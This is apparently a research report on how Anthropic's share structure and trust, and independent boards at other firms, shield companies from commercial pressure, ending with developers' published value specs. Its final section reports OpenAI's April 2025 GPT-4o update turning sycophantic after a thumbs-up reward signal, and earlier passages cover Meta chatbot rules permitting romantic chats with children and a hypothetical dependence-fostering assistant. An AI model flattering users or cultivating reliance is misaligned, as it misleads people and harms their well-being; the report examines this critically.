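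### The structure at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
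| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |

The general vote settles most stockholder decisions, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of this vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity,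 which would cut their combined stake to about 2% but leave their voting majority intact.

Two events could weaken that majority. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a 60–40 split among the public becomes the overall result. The share also lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

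The final prospectus kept this division of power. By Zinner's reading, the founders still have 50.1% of the general vote and the trust still elects four of seven directors, though one of them needs an extra approval. The main additions were financial details. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock alongside the public offering. Amazon was to own 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither would have a general vote.

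Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google may tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published version. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company. But a missed revenue target could make the board hesitate to withdraw a popular product, even if nobody threatened a trustee or director.

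### The seventh director

The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but that majority depends on one seat. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and stockholders elect another three in the general vote, which the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

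The consent rule appears to be a recent concession. loops lists four seats for the trust in its description of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, and doesn't mention a consent rule. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic has told investors that it counts as one of these "controlled companies".

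Suppose Anthropic built the warmer assistant, the founders wanted to release it, and the trustees objected. The trustees could replace the three directors they appoint with people who shared their view, but that would give them only three of the board's seven votes, one short of a majority.

If the seventh director agreed with them, the board could stop the release and dismiss the chief executive if he resisted. If she agreed with the founders, the release would go ahead by four votes to three, and the trustees could not remove her without the committee's consent. If the seat were empty, the board would split three to three, and the chief executive would decide if the casting vote in the September charter had survived the listing. Even without that casting vote, a tie would not stop the release, because staff can ship an update without a board resolution.

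The trustees therefore need four votes to intervene, and the founders can block them by denying them the fourth. This also weakens the trust when the two sides negotiate over a candidate, because the seat stays empty if they fail to agree, which hurts the trustees more. So the trustees have a reason to nominate someone the founders like, even though that director is there to judge disputes with the founders.

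The trust is in a stronger position when Anthropic needs the board's approval, for example to issue stock or sell the company. Three trust-elected directors and an independent-minded seventh could refuse. The seventh director is also hard to remove, since neither side can do it alone, and she may be the most independent person on the board. So the trust has a better chance of blocking large transactions than product updates. That matches what Anthropic built it for, but revenue is most likely to change a developer's account of human goods through product updates.

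All of this assumes that directors vote as the trustees would like. Directors owe their duties to Anthropic, and they may disagree with the people who appointed them. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine its directors' everyday decisions. It can only replace them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers wanted to be able to correct their mistakes. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the stockholders could together change the trust, and so could the trustees and the board until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow with the trust's power. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" and argued that such an unusual arrangement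 was unlikely to be right the first time.

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority was. That omission led to the best-known criticism of the trust, Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). If investors could abolish the trust, they might never need to, because the trustees would know that opposing them was pointless. Stein-Perlman could think of almost no reason for Anthropic to hide the percentages unless they were embarrassing.

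The thresholds for stockholders to override the trust turned out to be fairly demanding. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which summarises the earlier charter, puts the initial threshold at 75% of the voting power. A year after the trust's final seat came due, it rose to 85%, with an alternative route that included the votes of 75% of the founders' common stock. Amazon and Google had no votes. Changing the trust's rights in the charter also required three-quarters of the board, which on a board of five meant four directors, at least two of them elected by the trust. After reading the charter, Stein-Perlman became somewhat less worried but noted that the unpublished trust agreement might contain an easier route. Two years later, loops found nothing in the September charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

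The listing reduced the danger from outside investors. Class A holders have 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders as long as the founders agree. Investors who wanted to remove a trust that was costing them money would need the founders' help.

The founders now deserve the most scrutiny. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Class E exists to give employees a vote on a few such protections. Founders who wanted to weaken the trust for a bad reason would therefore have to persuade the staff, which would be hard because many of them know the products well and joined because of the company's mission.

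The employees' vote is a weaker safeguard when the trustees oppose something that would make the staff a lot of money. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but employees can own other stock whose value depends on growth, and they work for the founders. In 2023 most of OpenAI's employees, many of whom had shares to sell, sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's staff might behave differently, but the dispute in which the trust mattered most could resemble that one. Rijo adds that employees forfeit their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, so anyone who quit in protest and joined a competitor would lose the vote.

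### The documents now on file

Most of the governing documents are now public. Rijo's inventory of the October filing's exhibits includes five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. Nineteen days earlier, loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a voting agreement that might limit how the trust used its share. Rijo's inventory lists no document called a voting agreement.

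This largely settles Stein-Perlman's complaint, though it took more than two years and a stock market listing. Private companies rarely publish such contracts, and Anthropic had said from the start that the trust was an experiment it might adjust. But Anthropic was also citing the trust as a reason to have confidence in its governance, while outsiders could not check who could abolish the trust. Anthropic is now more open on this point than OpenAI, which has not published the contract between its foundation and its PBC.

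The agreements set out what the trustees may do but contain very little about what they have done. The trust has no duty to make public filings of its own. Outsiders cannot see what information it has requested, what advice it has given, or whether Anthropic followed it.

### From a trustee to Claude

A trustee who thinks Claude flatters people too much cannot order anyone to change it. Popular AI notes that Anthropic, in the October filing, expressly denied the trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustee would first need a majority of the trustees to agree. They could then elect or replace a director, who would have to persuade at least three other board members. The board could instruct the chief executive or, in the extreme case, appoint a new one. Only then would the decision reach the staff who write Claude's constitution, choose the reward signals and decide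 which metrics can block a release. An update can be in use for months before a dispute gets through all these stages.

Trustees can give advice more quickly than they can change the board. When the national security expert Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic said the trust advises the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks, as well as choosing directors. A private conversation between a trustee and Dario Amodei might achieve more than a contested vote, but it would leave no public record, and Amodei could ignore the advice.

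The trustees' advice also depends on what they are told. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, a designated staff member had to report to the board and the trust every quarter and point out any failures to comply. The trustees already have the power to request the same kind of report on sycophancy and emotional dependence, and would not need any votes on the board to do so. Anthropic has not announced any regular report to them on these subjects.

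### A record of appointments

Most of what the public knows about the trust's work is which directors it has elected and which trustees it has chosen. None of these appointments put revenue or growth at stake, so none tested the trust against commercial pressure. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the trust's critics describe a case in which the trustees, or directors acting on their concerns, blocked a profitable decision, or one in which the trustees tried to and failed.

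The trust is therefore untested. Its directors may have changed important decisions in private, or Anthropic's executives may have dropped ideas they expected those directors to oppose. The late appointments are a little more informative than the silence, because they suggest that the trustees were content to let the founders lead. That could reflect justified confidence in the founders or little desire to do the job.

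### Insurance against whom?

The best argument for the trust is that it can work without confrontation. In an ordinary company, even conscientious directors pay attention to investors, who can remove them. Three of Anthropic's directors know that trustees with no shares will judge their work, so they can argue for withdrawing a profitable product without worrying about losing their seats. Morley and colleagues, who worked for Anthropic and so are not neutral, call the trust a "modest experiment". It is unusual for a modest experiment that investors put more than $80 billion into a public offering although they could not hope to elect most of the board.

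The trust may also matter more later. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On this view, the company relies on its founders while they are there and will rely on the trust under their successors, who may care less about the mission.

That plan is sensible, but it differs from the one Anthropic announced in 2023. At the time, the company justified transferring seats gradually by arguing that checks and balances become more important as a company matures and affects more people. In November 2026, when Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, the trust's majority came to depend on a committee that the founders will probably control.

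Anthropic could reply that founder control is a defence against commercial pressure. Without the Class F share, public investors would elect three directors, and they would probably be less patient than people who have promised to give away most of their wealth. This argument is reasonable as applied to investors, but weaker as applied to the founders' own mistakes. A founder who gives away 80% keeps shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price. Morley and colleagues report that the founders also believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads commercially. Someone who sincerely believes this can approve a lucrative product because they think it will benefit humanity. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell scholar, warned in Ortutay's article that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Outsiders could ask those questions, but their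 answers would need to have some influence on the company's decisions.

Observers disagree about whether the present trustees are the right outsiders. Lichtenberg lists four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and no alignment researcher has been a trustee since Christiano left. A defender could answer that trustees choose directors and can ask for expert help, and that Bernanke has endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

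The gap for users' well-being is different, because none of the four trustees is known for studying emotional dependence, child development or persuasive technology. Shah's work in health comes closest. Anthropic's announcements show that it values other expertise in trustees. It connected Fontaine's appointment with national security and Bernanke's with the economy. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah spoke of geopolitical competition, though Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by October 2026. Picking directors who will turn down money probably depends more on judging character than on knowing psychology. But someone still has to recognise that a rise from 1.5% to 1.8% on a dependence survey deserves a question, and the trustees could fill their empty seat with a person who would.

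## What independent boards and foundations outside AI have withstood

A trustee who notices a worrying survey result still needs the power to act on it. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation has existed in its present form long enough to show what happens when someone uses that power. Ice cream makers, breweries, newspapers and a social network have tried similar arrangements, some for decades, and several have faced owners, buyers or advertisers with different aims.

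### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, in a deal it valued at $326 million. Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on political causes for years, and its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, wanted that to continue. The merger agreement, which Cohen filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), therefore divided authority. Unilever ran finance and operations, had the last word on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting some of the directors. An eleven-member board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. If a majority of the board reasonably judged a step inconsistent with the brand, it could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Seven of the eleven were independent directors who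 chose their own successors, and Unilever promised to remove one only if most of the seven asked it to.

The board's power covered individual products, unlike that of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Unilever owned every share, so the board's authority depended on Unilever's promise.

The promise seems to have had some effect for two decades. The independent directors, giving their side in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), write that the board prevented the closure of a Vermont plant, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. If their account is accurate, the board withstood commercial pressure several times, at a cost to the company.

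In 2021 Ben & Jerry's resolved to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever in protest. In 2022 Unilever sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent, and the independent directors sued. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to give $5 million to groups that the board's chair would name and $20 million, over at least ten years, to an organisation that supports Palestinian farmers.

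The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board over a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later blocked an Inauguration Day post because it mentioned Donald Trump. They also allege that a senior executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him or get rid of the directors. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026).

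In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within days Magnum adopted new rules for the board, including a nine-year limit on directors' service that counted years already served. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. According to the directors, a Unilever lawyer had once said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," but a retroactive term limit has much the same effect.

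Magnum says its changes fit the merger agreement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. It also accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. A board that picks its own members can behave badly, and an owner may reasonably want a remedy. The agreement provided one but left the decision to the other independent directors.

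The outcome of the lawsuit depended on who could enforce the agreement, a detail that few people noticed in 2000. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The text signed that April was narrower. It let two named people sue over such things as staff benefits, the living-wage policy, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for small suppliers, and it let directors sue over removals and appointments. The clauses on the social mission and the brand could be enforced only by the parties to the agreement, which were Unilever's subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever was about to own.

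In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension with" the limits on its directors' power to sue, but held that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments they say Unilever missed. Magnum welcomed the decision and told Just Food that Ben & Jerry's was thriving under its ownership. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen argues that the company added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson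 says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, but after the first ten, the company could stop contributing if the foundation's activities ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Its funding stopped in April 2025. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls and governance, which the foundation disputes. Magnum evicted the foundation's three employees in July 2026, according to Alfred's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (2026).

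By December the foundation expected to close at the end of the year, and the suit was continuing. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) also reports that the brand had more than $1 billion in revenue and that its sales had grown more than 9% in the third quarter, so Magnum has not lost much business over the board's removal.

The court may still find the term limit unlawful, but the board has failed as a safeguard. By 2020 it had operated fairly peacefully for twenty years under a contract with no end date, and someone examining it then would probably have judged it strong.

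### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark, foundations control many of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Typically, a founder gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation and can't take the shares back. The foundation has no owners. Its board votes the shares as its charter directs, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

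Many of these foundations hold shares with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77% of the votes. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the foundation keeps a majority of the votes as long as it owns more than about 9% of the capital.

Danish companies owned by foundations have done about as well as others, though economists had reasons to expect them to do badly. Nobody at a foundation gets richer when the company prospers, and no outsider can buy the company and replace poor managers. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested that expectation for three decades. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used data on the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations were about as profitable as the rest and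 relied less on debt. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less, survive longer, and score higher on an index of long-term conduct in finance, investment and employment.

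About 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, against about 10% of others, according to a figure from this line of research that supporters of foundation ownership often cite. Those survival rates imply yearly exit rates of about 1.3% and 5.6%.

Selection could explain much of that gap. Founders usually create a foundation late in life, to hold a company that has already outlived most of its rivals. If established companies of every kind closed or merged at 2% a year, about 45% would last another forty years, whoever owned them. Researchers can compare firms of similar age, size and industry, but they can't observe how much a founder cared about the company's character, and a founder who gives it away permanently probably cared a lot. The results on profitability are more reliable for this report's purpose, because they only need to show that foundation control doesn't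 ruin a company, and they show that fairly well.

The studies by Thomsen and his colleagues don't show that foundation ownership protects customers. The researchers measure long-term conduct by low debt, steady investment and stable jobs, and a company could have all of these and still sell something that harms the people who buy it. Carlsberg's foundation has used beer profits to pay for scientific research since the nineteenth century, which may be admirable but isn't a safeguard for drinkers.

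Foundations also use their votes for commercial ends. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk, which was losing ground in the market for obesity drugs, announced that its chairman and six other independent directors would leave. The foundation that controls the company's votes had wanted a faster and more thorough change of the board than they did. It prevailed within weeks, and its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chairman of the company.

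That appointment also brought the foundation and the company closer together. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined more than a hundred Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that those whose foundations kept more distance from the company's management, for instance by having fewer directors in common, performed better. The correlation concerns financial performance and may not be causal, but it is one more reason to worry about the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

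The comparison with AI developers is weakest on capital. Danish foundations mostly own companies that pay for growth out of profits, whereas OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses. The nearest Danish precedent is a modest one, from Carlsberg. Until 2007, the brewer's foundation had to own a majority of its capital. The foundation changed its charter that year to require only a majority of the votes, and in 2008 Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control, but it had relaxed the rule that limited how much outside money the company could take.

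### Newspapers and a news agency

Publishers have a conflict much like an AI developer's. They tell readers what is true and important, but they get money from advertisers and owners who may prefer another version. Three well-known arrangements set up a body to protect against this pressure, and the powers they give it differ greatly.

| Body | Could veto | Could only object to |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Trust, which has owned the Guardian since 1936 | Any sale, and the choice of editor | Nothing, though by custom it leaves the journalism to the editor |
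| Holder of the Reuters founders share, created in 1984 | A takeover, or changes to protected parts of the company's constitution | Budgets, staffing and coverage |
| Dow Jones special committee, created in 2007 | The appointment or dismissal of the top editors | Budgets, coverage, and pressure on an editor to resign |

The Scott Trust exists to secure the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. It has an endowment of about £1.3 billion, much of which came from selling a used-car advertising business. The money has covered years of losses at the newspaper and made it easier for the paper to offend advertisers. In 2015 HSBC paused its advertising in the Guardian around the time the paper exposed the conduct of the bank's Swiss arm. The same month, the columnist Peter Oborne resigned from the Daily Telegraph, which has no such trust, and accused it of playing down stories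 about HSBC to keep the bank's advertising. The Telegraph denied the accusation.

The Guardian stopped taking ads from fossil fuel companies in 2020 and from gambling companies in 2023 because it judged their products harmful. An AI developer deciding whether to refuse a profitable category of ads would face a similar choice. The trust is the paper's only shareholder and takes no dividend, so no investor was expecting a share of the lost profit. The trust appears to have withstood the commercial pressure with help from other causes, including payments from readers.

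The Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, protects only what its founding purpose covers. In December 2024 it approved the sale of the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, a much younger company, although journalists at both papers went on strike to oppose the sale. The trust's founding aim names the Guardian, and its managers could argue that selling a weaker paper served that aim.

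When the news agency Reuters listed on the stock market, it gave a founders share to a company run by independent trustees. The share lets the trustees outvote all other shareholders if someone tries to take control, and the rules barred anyone from owning 15% or more of Reuters. In 2007 the Thomson Corporation offered to buy Reuters in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company about 53% of the combined business. The trustees agreed. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said the future of Reuters came before its principles, because the principles would mean nothing if the company wasn't strong enough to continue.

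He may well have been right. The family promised to uphold the principles, and Reuters remains a respected agency. But the trustees had a complete veto over this kind of change of ownership and waived it because they thought the company needed a richer owner. An AI developer's trustees could end up making the same argument every time the developer raised money.

Reuters later gained better protection through an ordinary sales contract. When Thomson Reuters sold control of its financial data business in 2018, the buyer agreed to pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year for thirty years. The newsroom therefore has an income that doesn't depend on pleasing its parent company each year.

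In 2007, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp wanted to buy Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal. Some members of the Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, feared that he would interfere with the journalism. To win them over, News Corp agreed that a committee of five outsiders would have to approve any appointment or dismissal of the paper's top editor. The editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure in April 2008, about four months after the deal closed. Committee members complained that the company had told them only once his departure was settled. Because Brauchli had resigned, they had no dismissal to veto, and they then approved Murdoch's choice of successor.

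Something similar had happened at The Times of London after Murdoch bought it in 1981. Independent directors had to approve the dismissal of an editor, but Harold Evans resigned from the post under pressure a year later.

The Journal has since published articles that Murdoch's friends and allies disliked. In July 2025 it reported on a letter bearing Trump's name in an album made for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Trump sued the paper and Murdoch. The paper may still be independent, but no public evidence suggests that the committee is the reason.

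### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook's parent company, Meta, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board will eventually need more.

The board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must reply but may refuse. OpenAI's expert council on well-being, which advises the company, resembles the board only in this second, weaker power.

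The Oversight Board's power to bind Facebook has worked, including in an important case. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump but ruled that the company could not suspend him indefinitely without a standard for doing so. Facebook then set a term of two years. But even a reviewer with secure funding depends on the company for facts. Later that year the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that treated prominent users' posts differently.

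On 7 January 2025 Meta changed its general rules, cutting fact-checking and easing restrictions on what users could say about immigration and gender identity, as BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* describes. It also stopped looking proactively for less serious violations, according to BOOM's *Meta Made Sweeping Moderation Changes ‘hastily’, Says Oversight Board*, so moderators might not see some abusive posts unless a user reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the changes by saying that strict moderation had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship.

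The Oversight Board gave its first official response to Meta's moderation policy changes in April, according to *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the board objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior study of their effect on human rights. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg’s “updated” recipe for Meta* treats the changes as a retreat from a human rights policy that Meta adopted in 2021. The board overturned Meta's rulings on two posts about immigration in a decision that bound the company, but it could only recommend that Meta identify who might be harmed by the new rules.

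Commercial pressure was not the only possible motive for the changes, which came just before Trump's second inauguration. Meta may have wanted to please the new government, save on moderation, or follow Zuckerberg's sincere views on free speech. But the episode does show that Meta had ceded control over only a small number of individual posts to the board and still controlled the rules that apply to billions.

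An AI developer could easily repeat the pattern. A panel with binding power over single conversations could order the company to apologise to one user whom the warmer assistant had made dependent, but the company could keep training the assistant with the same reward signals. To be useful, the panel would need binding power over a whole update.

### What carries over to an AI developer

The arrangements differ most clearly in who controls the votes. The Scott Trust and the Danish foundations can replace the people who run the company, and nobody can abolish them by rewriting a subsidiary's rules. The boards at Ben & Jerry's and Dow Jones had only promises from an owner. Voting control carries over well to AI developers, because special classes of stock, like those that OpenAI's foundation and the LTBT hold, can preserve it however many new shares a company sells.

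Voting power doesn't protect trustees from a company's need for money, though. Carlsberg's foundation and the Reuters trustees both loosened their own rules without losing a vote, because they concluded that the company needed capital or a stronger owner. A developer that must raise tens of billions of dollars a year will put its trustees in that position far more often than a brewer does, and investors can apply this pressure without threatening anyone, simply by declining to invest.

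Independent money is therefore the hardest feature to copy. The Scott Trust's endowment would cover about two weeks of losses at OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and no trust could support a frontier developer that refused revenue for a long time. But a fund could support the reviewers. Meta's $280 million would pay for a staff of psychologists and statisticians for many years, at a cost an AI developer would hardly notice. A fixed payment over decades, like the one Reuters News receives, would free them from annual negotiations. Ben & Jerry's foundation lacked this protection, because its income depended on remaining acceptable to the company it might criticise.

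A right to sue costs even less, but it needs precise drafting. The Ben & Jerry's agreement created one for wages and for the company's presence in Vermont, but not for the social mission. An AI developer could name the people who may enforce each commitment, let them sue in their own names, and pay their legal costs. Investors might object in some cases, but those are the cases where the right would be worth most to the public.

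A narrow mandate makes a breach easier to see. Anyone can tell whether a committee approved an editor's dismissal, but people can keep disagreeing about whether a statement on Gaza belongs to the "historical social mission" of an ice cream company. Narrow rules are also easy to get around, though, as Brauchli's resignation and Meta's rewriting of its policies showed. A developer might promise not to ship any update that raises the share of surveyed users who score as dependent by more than 0.1 percentage points, unless a committee consents in writing. Outsiders could check that rule if they saw the survey. The company could still switch to a questionnaire that scores fewer users as dependent, so the committee would also need control over the questions.

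## Comparing published values with what the model is trained to do

Unlike a charter or a trust, a published value specification gives nobody power over the developer. If it works, it works because readers can see what the developer has promised and complain when its models do something else.

If ChatGPT tells a man that his hopeless business plan is brilliant, he can't know whether OpenAI wanted that answer or made a mistake unless the company has published how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company publishes its spec partly because a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Critics can also dispute the wording and compare versions to see what the company has dropped. These checks protect users only as far as the developer wants to avoid embarrassment.

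What a model is trained to do can be quite far from its developer's published values. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. The company confirmed that it was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta would probably have left them out if it had been required to publish the guidelines.

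### What the two texts promise

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. It applies to the models behind OpenAI's products, including those that other companies build on. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution applies to the general-access Claude models, but not to some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

The October 2026 Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Some of the wording most relevant to commercial pressure comes from earlier versions or from OpenAI's descriptions of them, so the table gives dates.

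| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | "Care" is one of five core values (October 2026) | Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now |
| Flattery | The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (October 2026) | Claude should not flatter |
| Dependence | Discourages "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant" (October 2025) | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
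| Engagement | OpenAI intends not to optimise answers for "non-beneficial time-on-site" (March 2026) | Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance" |
| The company's interests | The model must not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" (October 2025) | Beyond harms that Claude's conduct causes it, Anthropic's interests "should not receive any special weight" |

The wording on dependence comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which summarise a section on users' ties to other people. The rule on revenue comes from the October 2025 Spec. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Anthropic relies more on explanation than on examples. In its constitution, it observes that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses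 at the expense of their long-term interests, and hopes people will return to Claude for the reasons they return to a trusted person who cares about them.

Both texts leave some room for the company's own interests. The 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. But the constitution also tells Claude not to value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake, so it would be a strained reading of "financial" to say that Claude harms the company by letting a lonely subscriber leave.

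Neither document would settle the hypothetical case of the warmer assistant. A critic could quote both against the update, but the company could reply that most of its users endorse their reliance, or that their extra time on the site is beneficial. Neither document sets a threshold that would prove the company wrong.

Each company can change its text without anyone else's consent. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an edit, and what the company calls "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. OpenAI doesn't name these stakeholders or explain whether any one of them could block a change. A small team led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and the LTBT has no known power over edits to it.

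OpenAI's published values are easier to compare over time because the company keeps a public archive of every version since February 2025. Anthropic replaced a short list of principles from 2023 with an entirely new document in 2026, so a line-by-line comparison would show little.

Other developers publish less, though this is changing. Constantin reports that Microsoft released a rulebook for its AI in September 2026. Google has published short policy guidelines for its Gemini app. xAI has posted system prompts (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) for its chatbot Grok. A system prompt can reveal a clumsy instruction, but not what the company rewarded in training.

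### The update of April 2025

The hardest known test of OpenAI's text came about ten weeks after the company published the second version of the Spec. That version already had a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic", which said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the rule was a user-level default. Users could therefore ask for flattery, but otherwise the model should have followed the rule.

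In mid-April OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework, the rules under which it can hold back a model over severe risks, and said it would handle persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec. But OpenAI had no test that could block a launch if a model broke the Spec's rule on flattery.

OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says its reward signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Spec and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

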